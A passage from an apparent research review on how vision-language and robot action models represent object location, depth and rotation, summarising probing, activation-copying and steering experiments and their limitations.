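| Name of the requested object | Arm changes side | Arm changes side | No change |
| Location to reach for | No change | Arm changes side | Arm changes side |

The vectors that the action expert received matched the last row. Copying them had large effects in the second and third comparisons, but in the first, the magnitude of E never exceeded 0.022. The effect came mainly from one to three neighbouring layers. In MolmoBot, copying the input from layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway to the other object.

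In the early layers of the vision-language model, the image vectors carried the layout and the noun's vectors carried the requested object. In one case, copying the vectors for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left sent the arm to the right, because the banana was on the right in the current scene. In later layers, the instruction's vectors carried the location. The clearest evidence is that copying these vectors between runs with identical instructions still redirected the arm, so they must have taken in the location from the image.

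The researchers then built versions of MolmoBot whose action expert used only layers 23 to 25 of 36. Over 3,000 simulated attempts, these succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the full model. When the researchers adapted the original model to use a single layer, it succeeded 44.5% of the time with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. A restricted version of π0.5 completed 67 of 100 attempts on a physical robot, compared with 64 for the original. These attempts covered whole tasks in scenes outside the copying experiment, so the selected layers contain enough information for more than the first reach.

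This is the best evidence here that spatial information guides action. It is limited mainly because the copying experiment used only 13 pairs of objects, two locations and the first moment of each task. The "location" could instead be a plan for moving the arm, as the researchers acknowledge. Starting the arm from different places would help separate the two, because the movement would have to change while the object's location stayed the same. The experiment also doesn't show that any of the structure came from text, since these models learned from images and robot movements as well.

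### Positions attached to words

Vision-language models without a robot attached also seem to store locations in the vectors for words. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, placed pictures of objects at 16 positions on a four-by-four grid, over ordinary backgrounds. They asked questions such as "Is there a dog?" and recorded the vector for "dog" each time. From each vector, they subtracted the object's average over all 16 positions:

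s(dog, position) = h(dog, position) − average of h(dog) over positions

They then averaged s over many objects to get a vector for the position itself, which they call a spatial ID. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these vectors formed an approximate grid, with the word "left" near the positions on the left. The word and the visual position therefore share a direction. This is a simple link between language and vision, but within a single model that learned from paired images and text.

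The researchers tested whether these vectors affect answers by adding the vector for the opposite side to the vector for an object's word, much as Savietto and colleagues changed the colours that such models reported. In 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, this reversed the preference between the right answer and its opposite in about 64% of cases (the median across models), compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The high rate for random vectors is a reason for caution. In a related test, the researchers made the added vectors about five times as long as the word's own vector, so the experiments are stronger evidence that position vectors can control answers than of how the models normally work.

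The models' mistakes are more informative about normal use. When two of the models answered a left–right question wrongly, their position vectors also tended to encode the wrong locations for the objects. In one example, adding the correct position vector fixed the answer. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, which checks whether correcting a wrong representation also corrects the output.

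Information about an object's location may be spread widely over the image before it reaches a word. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images of two coloured squares. Swapping the vectors at the squares' positions didn't reliably change which square the model placed on the left, because information about their order was distributed across the background. A researcher who examined only the objects' vectors could wrongly conclude that the image part of the model had no influence on the answer.

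### Why far things look up

A grid made of text lists every square directly. A photograph shows the world from one viewpoint, which mixes height with distance. If a camera is at height H above a flat floor, an object on the floor at distance z appears

fH / z

below the horizon, where f is a constant that depends on the lens. At twice the distance, the object appears half as far below the horizon, so it is higher in the picture. On a ceiling, the effect is reversed.

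Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, tested whether vision-language models treat whatever is higher in an image as farther away. In one existing set of photographs, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of questions about distance and lower in only 10.7%, so a model that used this shortcut could score well overall. The researchers also built a synthetic tunnel and placed objects anywhere around its walls, floor and ceiling, so that they could change an object's height in the image without changing its distance.

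The table compares questions that fit the shortcut with questions that contradict it. For photographs, the scores are percentages of right answers. For the tunnel, they are the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Photographs, farther is higher (%) | Photographs, farther is lower (%) | Tunnel, farther is higher | Tunnel, farther is lower |
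|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Same model, 2 million spatial examples | 60.9 | 24.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| NVILA-Lite 2B, 2 million spatial examples | 60.7 | 41.1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| RoboRefer 2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Extra training on spatial questions made the smaller Qwen model better at photograph questions that fit the shortcut and worse at those that didn't. In the tunnel, its score fell on questions that fit the shortcut and barely changed on the others. The strongest models largely overcame the problem in the tunnel, but not in the photographs. Photographs contain other clues to distance, such as apparent size and objects that block one another, so height may not be the only cause of the remaining gap there.

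To look for the same confusion in the vectors, Min and colleagues asked each question twice with the objects in opposite orders. They subtracted one vector from the other, which removes most of what the two questions have in common, and averaged the differences for each relation. Their measure of confusion is

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two averages. It is 0 if height and distance are independent, and 1 if "above" points the same way as "far" and "below" the same way as "close", with each pair opposite the other.

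Every model in the results table scored above zero, from 0.28 to 0.61, but this measure doesn't reliably identify the models that resist the shortcut. The original Molmo 7B had the lowest score, yet it was correct on 63.5% of the photographs that fitted the shortcut and only 34.9% of those that didn't. RoboRefer scored higher, at 0.36, and did much better on the photographs that didn't fit.

The consistency of a model's differences for "far" and "close" was a better guide to its accuracy. Measured in the tunnel, this consistency correlated at 0.76 and 0.80 with accuracy on the difficult questions in two sets of photographs. However, the vectors came from the end of the question, where the model is about to answer, so a model that often gets distances wrong would have less consistent differences for that reason alone. A better test of whether distance and height are separate would be to change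 the vectors along the "far" direction and check that answers about height stay the same.

Kang and colleagues also found height and depth mixed together in the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 7B. Raising an object's position vector changed the model's answers about whether the object was in front of or behind something. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this link, as its steering results pair "above" with "front" but one passage about the words' vectors pairs "above" with "behind". Only the second pairing matches the shortcut of treating objects higher in a photograph as farther away.

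### Turning objects and changing viewpoint

Height and distance become harder to separate once the camera can move. A robot also has to convert between the camera's frame of reference and its own. If an object is at x relative to the camera, its position relative to the robot is

Rx + t

where R is a rotation and t is the shift between the camera and the robot. If the camera faces the robot, an object on the left of the image is on the robot's right. For a camera on the robot's wrist, R and t change whenever the hand moves, even if the object stays still. Among the models in the copying experiment, π0.5 depended mainly on a camera of this kind.

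Karel's robot has a simple frame of reference of its own, since "move forward" depends on which way it faces. But it can face only four directions, and the text always shows the whole grid from above. A physical arm can turn an object by any angle, and a small error may stop two parts from fitting together.

*SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open vision-language models on simulated tabletop scenes with 15 camera viewpoints. Some questions used the camera's frame and others the robot's. The researchers trained linear probes on one set of objects and tested them on another, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising where particular objects belonged. The probes recovered positions well, scoring 35 to 50 points above chance, and did fairly well on which way objects faced. They did little better than chance on whether two blocks would fit together.

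The models' answers were often worse than the probes'. On questions about which of two cubes was above the other, the models were right 90.0% of the time when the upper cube also appeared higher in the image, but only 34.8% when it didn't. The probes scored between 81% and 96% on the same questions. The vectors therefore contained the three-dimensional relation, while the answers relied heavily on height in the image.

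Yang and colleagues then described an object's movement or rotation in words, without showing the result, and tested whether the vectors changed to match. As a baseline, they measured how often probes gave the expected answers when the description was about another object. After a described movement, probes gave the expected position more often than this baseline, by 12.2 percentage points for the object's word vector and 27.6 points for the vector at the end of the question. After a described rotation, the increases for the direction the object faced were only 0.6 and 4.7 points.

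The models seemed to detect that an object had turned, but not by how much. When the question stated which way the object faced at the start, accuracy rose by 50.7 points for rotations of 180° and fell by 3.3 points for rotations of 90°. We would expect this pattern if the models treated every rotation as a reversal. A test that used only opposite directions would have missed the problem.

The researchers also edited the vectors to see whether the answers depended on them. Shifting an object's image vectors towards the opposite position changed answers about above and below by about 37 points more than random edits did. For the direction an object faced, the effect was 14.8 points in ordinary questions but only 4.9 in questions that described a rotation. The models therefore use position fairly consistently, but mostly stop using the orientation shown in the image when they have to work out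 the result of a rotation.

Similar failures appeared when the models planned actions for a simulated robot arm. On the tasks that every model attempted, the open models succeeded 9.4% of the time on average when choosing one action at a time, and none exceeded 22.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 54.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.0%. Of the 18 open models, 17 got movements right more often than rotations. When a wrong action caused an attempt to fail, probes could usually recover the state before the action at least as well as when the model acted correctly, but they couldn't recover the result of a rotation any better than the text of the action or the earlier state alone would allow.

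This links the missing information to failures in action, but the researchers didn't test whether repairing the vectors made the robot succeed. They also probed only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether GPT-6 Astra plans better because it represents rotations or because it works around them.
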